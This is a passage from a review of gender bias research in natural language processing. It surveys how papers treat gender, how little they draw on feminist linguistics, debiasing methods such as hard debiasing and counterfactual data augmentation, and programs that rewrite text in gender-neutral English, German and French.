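| Non-binary-inclusive | Works with more than two genders | 1 (1%) | 4 (8%) |

The papers in the second round were more inclusive, but the two samples are not quite comparable. Only 77 of the first 126 papers were mainly about gender, while the team found the second set by searching for the word "gender". Authors who specialise in a subject probably treat it with more care, so some of the improvement may come from the search method. In more than half of the inclusive papers from the second round, the researchers also had trouble putting their principles into practice, for example because their data contained few non-binary people. The share of papers that left gender unexplained hardly changed between rounds.

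Devinney and colleagues also asked whether the papers drew on feminist, gender or queer studies, but they don't report how many did. In the first round, 57 papers discussed gender to some extent, many of them "rather shallowly and without citations". Only two acknowledged that gender is a social construction, which is a starting point for most work in gender studies. Therefore, probably very few papers made serious use of the field.

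The survey also coded how papers treated bias. In the first round, 51 papers compared how well software worked for women and for men, and 22 used job titles to measure bias. Only one paper in each round addressed erasure, where a group is missing altogether, although two in the first round and nine in the second looked at unequal representation. NLP researchers mostly measured something other than exclusion, which was the reformers' central complaint about "he" and "mankind".

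### Earlier and later surveys

Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on all kinds of social bias, not just gender. They concluded from their reading that the vast majority did not engage with relevant work outside NLP when proposing ways to measure or reduce bias, but they gave no count. They did count how often a paper's method suited its stated purpose. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation of jobs or other resources as a motive, but only four proposed a technique to address it.

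Papers on stereotypes were an exception. One widely used test of word embeddings adapts a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. Other papers examined the "double bind", in which people like a woman less if she succeeds at a job they associate with men, and one drew on Black feminist scholarship about how racism and sexism combine. So some feminist ideas reached NLP, but these examples concern stereotypes of women rather than the treatment of men as the default. By 2020, a prominent NLP paper by Blodgett and colleagues had recommended research on gender-fair language to its readers.

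Most of Devinney and colleagues' first round came from this list, so the agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2019) provides a more independent check. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Cao and Daumé III randomly sampled about 150 NLP papers that mentioned "gender", including some that were purely about grammar. Of the 84 that dealt with gender as a social category, 93% treated it as binary. Of those 84, 56 studied English, and only two of the 56 considered neopronouns or "they" for a particular person.

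Of the 27 papers in Cao and Daumé III's survey that dealt with both linguistic gender (the gender of words) and social gender (the gender of people), only three distinguished the two. This is the survey's most useful result for language reform, because a masculine generic is a masculine word for people who may not be men. Cao and Daumé III give the example "every policeman needs to hold others accountable", which refers to no particular man.

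A researcher who doesn't distinguish generic from specific "he" may count every "he" as a mention of a man, and so can't tell whether the writers discussed more men or used "he" for everyone. Some corpus linguists also count every "he", but they know that masculine generics exist and can warn their readers.

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers, including some from the social sciences. They too found that most research treated gender as binary, and added that it concentrated on English and a few other languages with plentiful data. They criticised researchers for defining bias narrowly and developers for seldom testing new models for it. The literature was growing fast, with 83 papers at the main NLP venues in 2019 and 107 in 2020, but they described it as "fractured across communities". Researchers often overlooked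 parallel work on gender bias even within NLP, so their neglect of feminist linguistics does not necessarily reflect hostility to feminism.

The most recent survey suggests that researchers now acknowledge treating gender as binary more often than they avoid doing so. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, including image generators, published over ten years at four leading venues. Of these, 155 did not define bias in words; 61 gave examples instead, and 94 relied on a formula or a score. Gender was the subject of 151 papers, and 138 of those considered only women and men, though 114 of the 138 called this a limitation.

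About a fifth of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' first round acknowledged that gender is not binary but didn't change their methods, and about a third did so in the second. In Ghosh and Wilson's sample, about three-quarters of the papers on gender did the same. The samples and coding differ, so these figures don't form a precise trend. Still, it seems to have become normal to acknowledge this limitation, though papers still commonly use two gender categories.

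### Citations of feminist linguistics

No one seems to have published a count of how often debiasing papers cite feminist linguistics. The surveys record whether papers treat gender as binary, but this is a poor substitute because much of the early feminist work did so too. Spender divided people into "plus male" and "minus male", and "he or she" covers only two genders. Devinney and colleagues would probably have coded an NLP paper that followed Spender closely as binary. A researcher can also draw on gender theory without discussing masculine generics. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), for instance, tests models using the philosopher Judith Butler's theory that people produce gender through repeated acts.

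Devinney and colleagues list every paper they read, so someone could easily make a rough count by searching those papers' bibliographies for Lakoff, Spender or Pauwels. Each citation would need careful reading, because it may be a passing mention or a disagreement. Cao and Daumé III, for instance, cite Lakoff as an example of an older view they reject, that linguistic forms correspond directly to gender. Ghosh and Wilson report that other researchers had cited Blodgett and colleagues' survey more than 1,400 times, often for its definitions of harm, yet only three of the 189 papers explicitly followed its advice when defining bias.

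The nearest thing to a citation count is *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023), which covers NLP as a whole. It analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 NLP papers, using software to sort the cited works into 23 fields. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Among citations to fields other than computer science, linguistics' share fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020. Together, the two figures for 2020 imply that about one citation in twenty went to linguistics that year.

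Wahle and colleagues also calculated a diversity index,

D = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of citations that goes to each field and the sum runs over all the fields. D is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

These figures show how rarely NLP researchers in general cite linguists of any kind. They don't isolate papers on bias, whose authors may read more widely, or separate feminist linguistics from other branches such as the study of sentence structure. NLP papers still cite linguistics more than papers in the average field do.

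Bartl and Leavy name three exceptions: Devinney and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Piergentili and colleagues, and *Transcending the "Male Code"* by Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023). *Transcending the "Male Code"* sorts most earlier work on gender bias into three groups: studies that looked for stereotypes, mainly of women, studies that traced abusive language, and studies that measured the distance between masculine and feminine words in embeddings. This work had largely ignored the habit of treating masculine words as neutral, and Seaborn and colleagues trace discussion of that habit through feminist writing back to Simone de Beauvoir.

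They therefore searched two public datasets for training virtual assistants, MASSIVE and ReDial, for masculine pronouns, gendered names and words such as "businessman". They counted words automatically using existing dictionaries and also read the text themselves. The gendered language they found tended to favour the masculine. Their study is much closer to what the reformers of the 1970s did than most debiasing research is, and they presented it at a conference on human–computer interaction rather than NLP.

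More NLP papers have since drawn on feminist scholarship. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) examines the beliefs about gendered language reform encoded in language models, and Bartl and colleagues adapt feminist experiments on readers. The criticism that NLP neglects this scholarship therefore fits work from the 2010s and early 2020s better than the newest research.

### Why researchers made little use of it

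One reason is that NLP researchers learned how to treat gender from each other's papers. Devinney and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which the researchers "follow the literature and address only binary gender". Once enough papers had done this, a newcomer could cite several of them to justify the same choice, even though none of them had justified it. Devinney and colleagues describe this as a culture of internal citation, a criticism they take from Blodgett and colleagues.

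In a 2021 paper that Devinney and colleagues discuss, Dayanık and Padó also used two genders, "to be compatible with existing datasets", and added that they did not mean to reject non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that using two genders is still a rejection. That seems harsh to Dayanık and Padó as a description of their motives, but the effect on non-binary people is the same whatever the motive.

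The datasets in turn reflected older habits of writing, which could limit the pronouns researchers were able to study. Cao and Daumé III (2021), in the longer journal version of *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, examined the instructions for labelling pronouns in English datasets. The examples in seven sets of instructions used "he" 37 times, "she" nine times and "they" seven times, never for a particular person. They also point out that news datasets are unlikely to contain singular "they", since the *Washington Post* accepted it only in late 2015 and the Associated Press in early 2017.

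The need for compatible data explains the use of binary categories better than it explains the lack of feminist scholarship. A researcher whose data contains only "he" and "she" can still say what those words are evidence of and cite people who have studied them. A 2020 workshop on gender bias showed that this is practical. The organisers required every author to state which harm the research addressed and who suffered it, and reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed the statements. Devinney and colleagues praise a later paper by Falenska and Çetinoğlu that explains the harm clearly, cites work from outside NLP and gives reasons for studying only two genders.

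Convenience probably mattered as well. A program can look up words on a list in seconds, and 46 of Devinney and colleagues' 176 papers used lists of gendered words, while 35 used matched pairs such as "king" and "queen". Finding masculine generics is much slower, as the German team found when it read press texts by hand. Blodgett and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore the outside literature may measure what is convenient instead of what matters most. Ghosh and Wilson found a similar motive behind the popularity of gender as a topic, since the reason researchers gave most often was that large datasets with gender labels already existed.

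The two fields also publish in different places and use different words. NLP researchers often call "he" a "male" pronoun, where linguists would call it masculine, and Devinney and colleagues found no standard vocabulary for gender within NLP. These differences make it harder for researchers in either field to find relevant work in the other. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* also describes a divide within NLP between papers on bias against women and papers on bias against LGBTQIA+ people. The few authors who go beyond an everyday understanding of gender mostly write about bias against LGBTQIA+ people, so someone working on "chairman" and "chairwoman" could easily miss their work.

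These explanations are all plausible and reinforce one another, but the evidence for them is mostly circumstantial. None of the surveys included interviews with the researchers, and the reasons they give in a paper may not be the ones that influenced them. *Thesis Distillation* (2023), a summary of doctoral research on bias and hate speech detection, goes further and argues that the weaknesses of debiasing methods result directly from leaving out social science. Testing that claim would require comparing methods that used the scholarship with methods that did not, which these surveys don't do.

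### Using a reform without citing it

A method can implement a reform even if the paper describing it doesn't cite the reform's source. A program that changes "fireman" to "firefighter" gives the same result whether or not its author has heard of Miller and Swift. Many of the reformers' proposals have become ordinary good style, so an engineer who copies replacements from a publisher's guide is using feminist linguistics indirectly. Omitting the citation in such cases is unfair to the reformers but doesn't make the method worse.

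The reformers' work also does little to help with the aims of much debiasing research. If a program makes more mistakes in sentences about women than in sentences about men, its developers may need better data, and studying the history of generic "he" won't help them get it. A survey that counted every such paper as neglecting feminist linguistics would exaggerate the neglect.

The neglect does more damage when a method changes the words that reformers studied. A program that doesn't distinguish a generic "he" from a specific one will rewrite both, as happened to the "He" in Bartl and Leavy's sentence about newsmen. NLP researchers have run into the same problem. A 2020 paper by Lu and colleagues, quoted by Devinney and colleagues, advises against swapping a gendered word when it refers to a named person, such as Queen Elizabeth, because the sentence would become "semantically incorrect".

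This rule leaves words about the Queen unchanged, but the presence of a name is the wrong test. In "The witness said he had seen the car", "he" may refer to a particular man who isn't named, and another person called Elizabeth could go by "he". Devinney and colleagues recommend distinguishing between words for specific people, for unknown people and for groups, which would give the program a better reason to leave a word alone.

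Methods that use matched pairs of words assume that the two words differ only in gender, an assumption feminist linguists had already challenged. Lakoff built much of her case in 1973 on pairs that look equivalent but aren't, and Devinney and colleagues find the same fault in "bachelor" and "spinster", since only the second is an insult. A developer who treats gender as the only difference between these words will also capture contempt for unmarried women. Other word lists tie gender to bodies. One list, used in several papers, counts "uterus" and "testosterone" as gendered by definition, which leaves out many transgender people.

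Linguistic knowledge can also help developers find words that a hand-made list would miss. English often marks gender with endings such as "-man" and "-girl", so Bartl and Leavy searched a large body of web text for words with such endings. Their catalogue has 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, including plurals, compared with 91 pairs in the list used by an earlier rewriting program.

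## Debiasing by editing word vectors and swapping gendered words

Two methods shaped much of the later debiasing research, and both depend on lists of paired words such as "he" and "she". Hard debiasing (2016) edits the embeddings a program has already learned, while counterfactual data augmentation (2018) changes the text the program learns from.

### Removing a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular set of word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, trained on Google News articles. The differences between these vectors can be used to fill in the last word of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same method produced "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" and "a father is to a doctor as a mother is to a nurse".

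Other programs were using these tables as a ready-made source of word meanings, so the researchers feared that those programs would amplify the stereotypes. They imagined a search engine ranking the nearly identical web pages of two computer science students, Mary and John. The search engine would rank John's page first because the table places "computer programmer" closer to men's names.

Hard debiasing begins by finding a gender direction, g. The researchers took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "daughter" and "son", and calculated the direction that best summarised the differences between the words in each pair. A single pair would have been too noisy, partly because "man" can also refer to people of either gender. This usage is an example of the masculine generic, the reformers' main complaint, but the researchers treated it here only as a source of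 measurement error.

The next step, neutralising, removes the gender component from each word that ought to be neutral:

w' = w − (w·g)g.

The program then rescales w' to length 1. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with g = (1, 0) pointing towards the feminine words and "nurse" at w = (0.6, 0.8). The gender component w·g is 0.6, so w' = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1).

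Neutralising "nurse" does not yet make it equally similar to "she" and "he". Suppose "she" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "he" at (−0.6, 0.8), and the program measures similarity by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. "Nurse" originally had a similarity of 0.96 to "she" and 0.28 to "he". After neutralising, the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so "nurse" is now closer to "he".

The last step, equalising, fixes this by giving both words in a pair the same non-gender component and gender components of equal size and opposite sign. Here "she" moves to about (0.71, 0.7) and "he" to (−0.71, 0.7), so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.7 to each.

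To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he" and had ten American crowd workers rate each one. A majority judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

The method also needs a list of words to leave alone, because a program should still associate "queen" with women. The researchers picked 218 such words using dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 for the full vocabulary. The 218 include "chairman", "spokesman", "salesman" and "congressman", so hard debiasing preserves the masculine meaning of some words that reformers wanted to replace.

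In the published results, the program produced the analogy "she is to salesperson as he is to salesman" both before and after debiasing, and seven of the ten workers called it stereotyped. Neutralising can't remove this analogy, because as long as "salesman" stays masculine, "salesperson" will be the more feminine of the two, even with no gender component of its own. This is a geometric version of the pattern Ehrlich and King described, in which the "-person" word ends up being used for women.

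### Measuring the bias that remains

The usual measure of bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. In one common version, X is eight men's names, Y is eight women's names, A is career words such as "salary" and B is family words such as "wedding". Each target word w gets a score,

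s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where the means run over the words a in A and b in B, and the cosine, cos, measures how similar two embeddings are. A positive score means that the name is closer to the career words. The effect size is

d = (mean s for X − mean s for Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A d of 0 means no difference between the men's and women's names, and the maximum is 2. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, a program shuffles the names between X and Y many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

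Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, found an effect size of 1.88, close to the maximum, on the WEAT career and family test for embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Such figures need some caution because WEAT systematically overestimates bias, according to a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

WEAT also can't distinguish masculine generics from mentions of men. Its test for art and mathematics counts "he", "him" and "his" as masculine words, so a sentence like "A mathematician checks his proof" strengthens the measured link between mathematics and men, even if the writer meant any mathematician. Reformers might accept that result, since they think such sentences do suggest men. But a developer can't tell from the score whether to change the pronouns or find more text about women.

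Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that hard debiasing hides much of the bias instead of removing it. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in the original embeddings, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% by chance.

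In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and had it predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time after debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. A rival method, which tries to confine gender to a single coordinate during training, did even worse on this test, since the classifier was still right 96.5% of the time.

The two-number example above makes the method look more thorough than it is. The real embeddings in this table have 300 numbers each, so removing one direction leaves 299 others. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program can infer the old association from these neighbours.

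Not all of this remaining structure reflects stereotypes. The most feminine words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would probably be neighbours even in a society without sexism. As Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out, "engineer" and "car" may also be close for reasons that have little to do with men. The 92.5% therefore overstates the problem. But when Gonen and Goldberg looked at job titles alone, the correlation between a job's original bias and its number of masculine neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61, so a program that screens job applications could still learn to favour men.

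Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same debiasing method. Bartl and Leavy's *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* compared hard debiasing with training on neutral text. Hard debiasing brought most of the gender-related WEAT scores to about zero, so it would have appeared successful on that test alone, but the accuracy of gender clustering rose from 66% to 93%.

Hard debiasing can also remove gender information that a program needs. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that should still hold after debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On embeddings trained on news text, the error rate was 9.3% without debiasing and 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing.

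### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation leaves the embeddings alone and balances the text. A program copies each training example, replaces every gendered word in the copy with its partner from a list, and trains the model on the original and the copy together. If D is the set of examples, each with a text x and a correct answer y, and c is the swap, the new training set is

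D ∪ {(c(x), y)}.

The answer y stays the same, because changing the gender should not change the answer. For example, the copy of "The doctor ran because he is late" is "The doctor ran because she is late", and the pronoun refers to the doctor in both sentences.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tried swapping gendered words after examining a standard dataset for working out whom a pronoun refers to. More than 80% of the entities mentioned by a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The researchers tested a neural system on sentences that mention two jobs and a pronoun. It did better when the right answer fitted the stereotype, by 27.2 points on the harder type of sentence. Debiasing cut that gap to 2.1 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary text only from 67.2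 to 66.5.

The reduction can't be attributed to swapping alone, because the treatment also replaced names with codes and used hard-debiased embeddings. On the development sentences, swapping and coded names without the debiased embeddings reduced the gap from 26.6 to 5.9 points.

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named the method and compared it with hard debiasing. They measured bias as the difference in a system's scores when "he" and "she" appear with the same job, averaged over many jobs. The perplexity figures in the table measure how badly a language model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

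| System | Method | Change in bias | Performance afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference system (accuracy 67.2) | Hard debiasing | −32% | 67.1 |
| Coreference system | Swapping with grammar rules | −66% | 67.4 |
| Coreference system | Both | −83% | 67.1 |
| Language model (perplexity 83.4) | Hard debiasing | −72% | 1,128 |
| Language model | Swapping with grammar rules | −46% | 84.0 |
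| Language model | Swapping every listed word | −85% | 83.6 |

Hard debiasing ruined the language model because the rest of the network had adapted to the old embeddings. Editing the embeddings before training avoids this problem, but the bias returned in a second coreference system that kept updating them during training. Swapping gendered words in the training data worked better overall, but its best result overstates its effectiveness because the bias test swaps every listed word in the same way as the training data.

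### Grammar and names

Even in English, a program needs more than a list of word pairs to swap gendered words. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her teacher", so the program has to identify the part of speech. Lu and colleagues also left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, such as Queen Elizabeth, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this can make the bias worse. If a text says that Tom is an executive and then "He is a successful and powerful executive", the swapped copy keeps "he", and the model is trained on the masculine version twice.

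They also swapped names, pairing 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names that were about as common and as strongly gendered. Instead of adding a swapped copy of each document, they replaced the original with a swapped version with a probability of one half. Name swapping reduced a measure of clustering among the originally biased words by 49% on average. A classifier could still recover the gender association of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia embeddings, so the method only partly solved the problem Gonen and Goldberg had identified.

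Some sentences have no sensible gender-swapped counterpart. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause". The sentence could be true of a transgender man, but a program that swaps mechanically would make it as common as the version with "she".

In languages with grammatical gender, changing a noun's gender also means changing the words that agree with it. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019), Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues give the Spanish example "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled). Changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera" also requires changing "el" to "la", "alemán" to "alemana" and "experto" to "experta". Their program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must agree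 with it, and generates the new forms. It produced the right form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

They then trained language models on the original text, text with simple swaps, and text with grammatical swaps. The table gives the models' log-probabilities for three versions of "the good engineer". A number closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

| Phrase | Original text | Simple swapping | Grammatical swapping |
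| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El ingeniero bueno (masculine) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (feminine) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

Simple swapping left the gap between the correct masculine and feminine phrases almost unchanged and made the ungrammatical phrase more probable than either. Grammatical swapping reduced the gap from 3.7 to 2.0. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, it reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

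The paper overlooks masculine generics. It translates "Los ingenieros son expertos" as "The male engineers are skilled" and converts the Spanish sentence to "Las ingenieras son expertas". In ordinary Spanish, the first sentence can describe a mixed group, while the second describes only women, so the swap changes who the sentence is about as well as its grammatical gender.

### Later versions of the two methods

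Hard debiasing in its original form suits programs that look words up in a fixed table. Current language models compute a word's representation from its context, so researchers have turned to modifying the model's internal representations and units, as in the 2026 work on neuron-level interventions.

One successor, INLP, removes gender information from those representations, and its scores show that a single measure can mislead. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, report that a BERT model treated with INLP preferred the stereotyped option in 49.2% of test items, close to the ideal of 50%. But it preferred a meaningful option to a meaningless one only 50.3% of the time, and choosing at random would produce about the same score on both measures.

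Swapping is still used, with fewer changes, mainly because larger models can now help with the wording. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, trained a model to produce the swapped sentences because word lists lead to ungrammatical text and miss unlisted words. Parihar and colleagues still swap from a list, but then have a larger language model rewrite each sentence with more context. They discard the 30% of results for which the smaller model's predictions are most uncertain and fine-tune that model on the rest.

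For GPT-2, the share of stereotyped preferences was 63.2% without treatment, 57.3% after ordinary swapping and 56.1% after the new method. Its preference for meaningful text fell from 77.5% to 69.6% with ordinary swapping, but only to 75.3% with the new method. The new method's main advantage over ordinary swapping is therefore in fluency. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the paper acknowledges that its swaps are mainly between two genders.

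### The methods and the reformers' aims

Suppose a training text contains "The chairman said he would resign". Lu and colleagues used a word list that pairs "chairman" with "chairwoman", so their method would add "The chairwoman said she would resign". A neutral rewrite would replace the original with "The chair said they would resign".

Suppose the text has 90 such sentences about a chairman and 10 about a chairwoman. After augmentation it has 100 of each, and "resign" appears equally often with "he" and "she". But "chairman" still appears only with "he" and "chairwoman" only with "she", and "chair" never appears. With neutral rewriting, all 100 original sentences use "chair" and "they", but readers no longer know the gender of any particular chair and might take "they" to mean the whole committee.

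Swapping gendered words is closest to feminisation, because it gives women equal space and keeps the gender marking. But a pair such as "étudiantes et étudiants" shows in one phrase that the writer means both women and men, whereas swapping turns "A chairman must declare his interests" into two rules, one for chairmen and one for chairwomen, and neither includes everyone. The version that swaps all the gendered words in randomly chosen documents is more like Richard Dawkins's wish to use feminine pronouns at random.

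The list also goes beyond what many feminists would want. It includes "poetess", "murderess" and "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that pairing "manager" with "manageress" brings back a masculine reading that "manager" has lost. The list also changes "Mr" to "Mrs", which marks the woman as married, four decades after reformers promoted "Ms" as a title that doesn't indicate marital status.

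Hard debiasing is closer to neutralisation, since it aims to make job titles carry no gender, but it changes only the associations between words and leaves the words themselves in place. In the example, "resign" would become equally similar to "he" and "she", while "chairman" would keep its masculine component and remain in any text that used it. All ten crowd workers rated "she is to chairwoman as he is to chairman" as an appropriate analogy. A supporter of feminisation might agree, but a supporter of neutralisation would see clear and needless gender marking. Within the method, only equalising resembles feminisation, because it puts "she" and "he" on equal terms.

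Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about the male default when they made these choices. Their review of earlier work mentions that "actor" is the unmarked form and "actress" the marked one, and cites a handbook on language and gender. But they wanted to stop software from discriminating without making the embeddings less useful, and a search engine has to handle the words people actually type, including "chairman". They hoped that less biased software would help "in a small way" to reduce bias in society.

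Swapping gendered words appealed to Lu and colleagues because comparing two sentences that differ only in gender is a controlled test of whether gender affects the result. Swapping also keeps "he" and "she" in the training text, and a coreference system needs those words to understand ordinary documents. Zmigrod and colleagues call it a "quick fix" for English, although *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* notes that the larger training set slows training.

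These reasons explain why the methods keep gendered words, but not why they include only two genders. A program could add a third copy of each sentence with "they", or a fourth with "xe", if it also corrected the verbs. The formula for equalising accepts sets of more than two words, so it could include "they", but it would need more than one gender direction. With only one, "they" would have exactly the same vector as either "he" or "she".

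## Rewriting text in neutral language and training models on it

Neutral rewriting removes words like "chairman" from the text, while hard debiasing and gender swapping both leave them in. Programs can now rewrite English in neutral language with very few grammatical mistakes, but the evidence is mixed on whether training on the rewritten text makes models less biased. Most of these programs also replace pronouns that refer to particular people, though the objection to generic "he" doesn't apply to those pronouns.

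### Rewriting English

Replacing "he" with "they" may also require changing verbs and other pronouns. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, built a rewriter that turns "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" into "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". It replaces words that have a single neutral equivalent, such as "he" and "fireman". A parser, which is a program that analyses sentence structure, then finds the subject of each verb. The subject of "grows" is "he", so the verb becomes "grow", but the subject of "is" is "dream", so "is" stays. "His" could become either "their" or "theirs", so the rewriter tries both and keeps the version to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the higher probability.

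Sun and colleagues ran these rules on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a neural network on the resulting pairs, so that it could rewrite a sentence in one step. They measured success with the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words an editor would have to substitute, delete and insert to turn the output into a correct human version, and N is the number of words in that version. For example, the rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", which has one wrong word in ten and therefore an error rate of 10%.

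The network rewrote that sentence correctly, but over 500 test sentences its error rate was 0.99%, compared with 0.63% for the rules, partly because it mishandled spaces and emojis. Leaving every sentence unchanged would have given an error rate of only 12.4%, since most words need no rewriting. Both the network and the rules made more mistakes on feminine sentences. "Her" can become "their" or "them", and about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine, so the network was trained on fewer feminine ones.

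Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, built a similar pair of programs. Their rules use a parser to choose between "their" and "them" and a grammar checker to correct the verbs. Users can also turn on a list of noun replacements, which changes "freshman" to "first-year student". It also changes "actress" to "actor" and "heroine" to "hero", making the masculine word the neutral one. Norwegian readers still showed a male bias after a similar policy.

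In this case the network did better than the rules that had produced its training data. The rules sometimes turned "He's worked" into "They are worked". The network mostly avoided this mistake after training on more than two million Reddit sentences. Its error rate was 0.02% on new Reddit sentences and 0.18% on film subtitles. But when Bartl and Leavy tried it on a mixture of web pages, news and Wikipedia, it often turned rare words into unintelligible text, so they used the rules instead.

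Neutral rewriting can also make sentences about two people ambiguous. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) includes the sentence "They advised them to give up smoking, but they wouldn't listen", which is grammatical but doesn't show who refused to listen. "She" and "he" could have made that clear. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by excluding sentences that contained both masculine and feminine pronouns. They warn that their model isn't suitable for general text.

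General-purpose language models can also rewrite text on request, but early ones were unreliable. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrote "She saw her play baseball" so that "they saw themselves" play. In *GATE X-E* (2024), a related study of translation, most of GPT-3.5's errors were either changes unrelated to gender or replies that the sentence needed no rewriting.

### Rewriting German, French and Italian

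Rules for rewriting text are much harder to write for languages with grammatical gender. The German noun "Leiter", for example, can mean "leader" or "ladder", and only the leader needs gender-inclusive wording. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) avoided writing such rules by starting with German sentences that already used gender-inclusive forms. They used a translation system to turn these sentences into English and back into German. English usually drops the gender, and about 90% of the inclusive forms came back as masculine generics. The resulting 8.8 million pairs of masculine and inclusive sentences could be used to train a network to undo the translation system's bias.

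The German rewriter still made many mistakes. On newspaper sentences with gendered words, its best version had an error rate of 13.2%, compared with 20.6% for the unchanged text and 15.0% for an earlier system with handwritten rules. The earlier system did better on masculine forms, but on feminine forms it did worse than leaving the text unchanged.

To find out whether such an imperfect rewriter is still useful, Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers to rate how gender-fair several German paragraphs were. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.79 for the originals, 2.93 for the automatic rewrites and 3.98 for rewrites by a human. About two-thirds said they would not prefer an error-free text with masculine generics to an inclusive one with mistakes. The team had recruited the volunteers through groups that campaign against gender discrimination, so these figures don't show what German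 speakers in general would prefer. Amrhein and colleagues reply that people who dislike inclusive language needn't use a rewriter, but this applies only to writers, because readers can't choose which version of a document they receive.

*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) replaces French plurals with collective nouns, whose gender doesn't depend on who is in the group. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal" (the avid readership funds the newspaper). The program looks up the noun in a dictionary of 315 entries, then changes the article, adjective and verb to match. Doyen and Todirascu chose neutral nouns because French speakers object to them less than to contracted pairs, though they acknowledge Spinelli and colleagues' evidence that neutral forms remove less of the male bias.

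Collective nouns can also change what a sentence means. One rewrite replaced the soldiers who had destroyed an armoured vehicle with the army, and so assigned responsibility to an institution. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, made a similar mistake when it changed a king's debt to "the merchants" of Lübeck into a debt to "the business". Its average word error rate was 12.3% without the dictionary, almost the same as for unchanged text, and 4.5% with it. The word error rate probably exaggerates this difference, because it counts a good neutral phrase as wrong if the human version uses a different one.

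The table compares the main systems.

| System | Test text | Unchanged (WER, %) | Rules (WER, %) | Neural network (WER, %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | English, five sources | 12.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | English, Reddit | 11.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | English, film subtitles | 14.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
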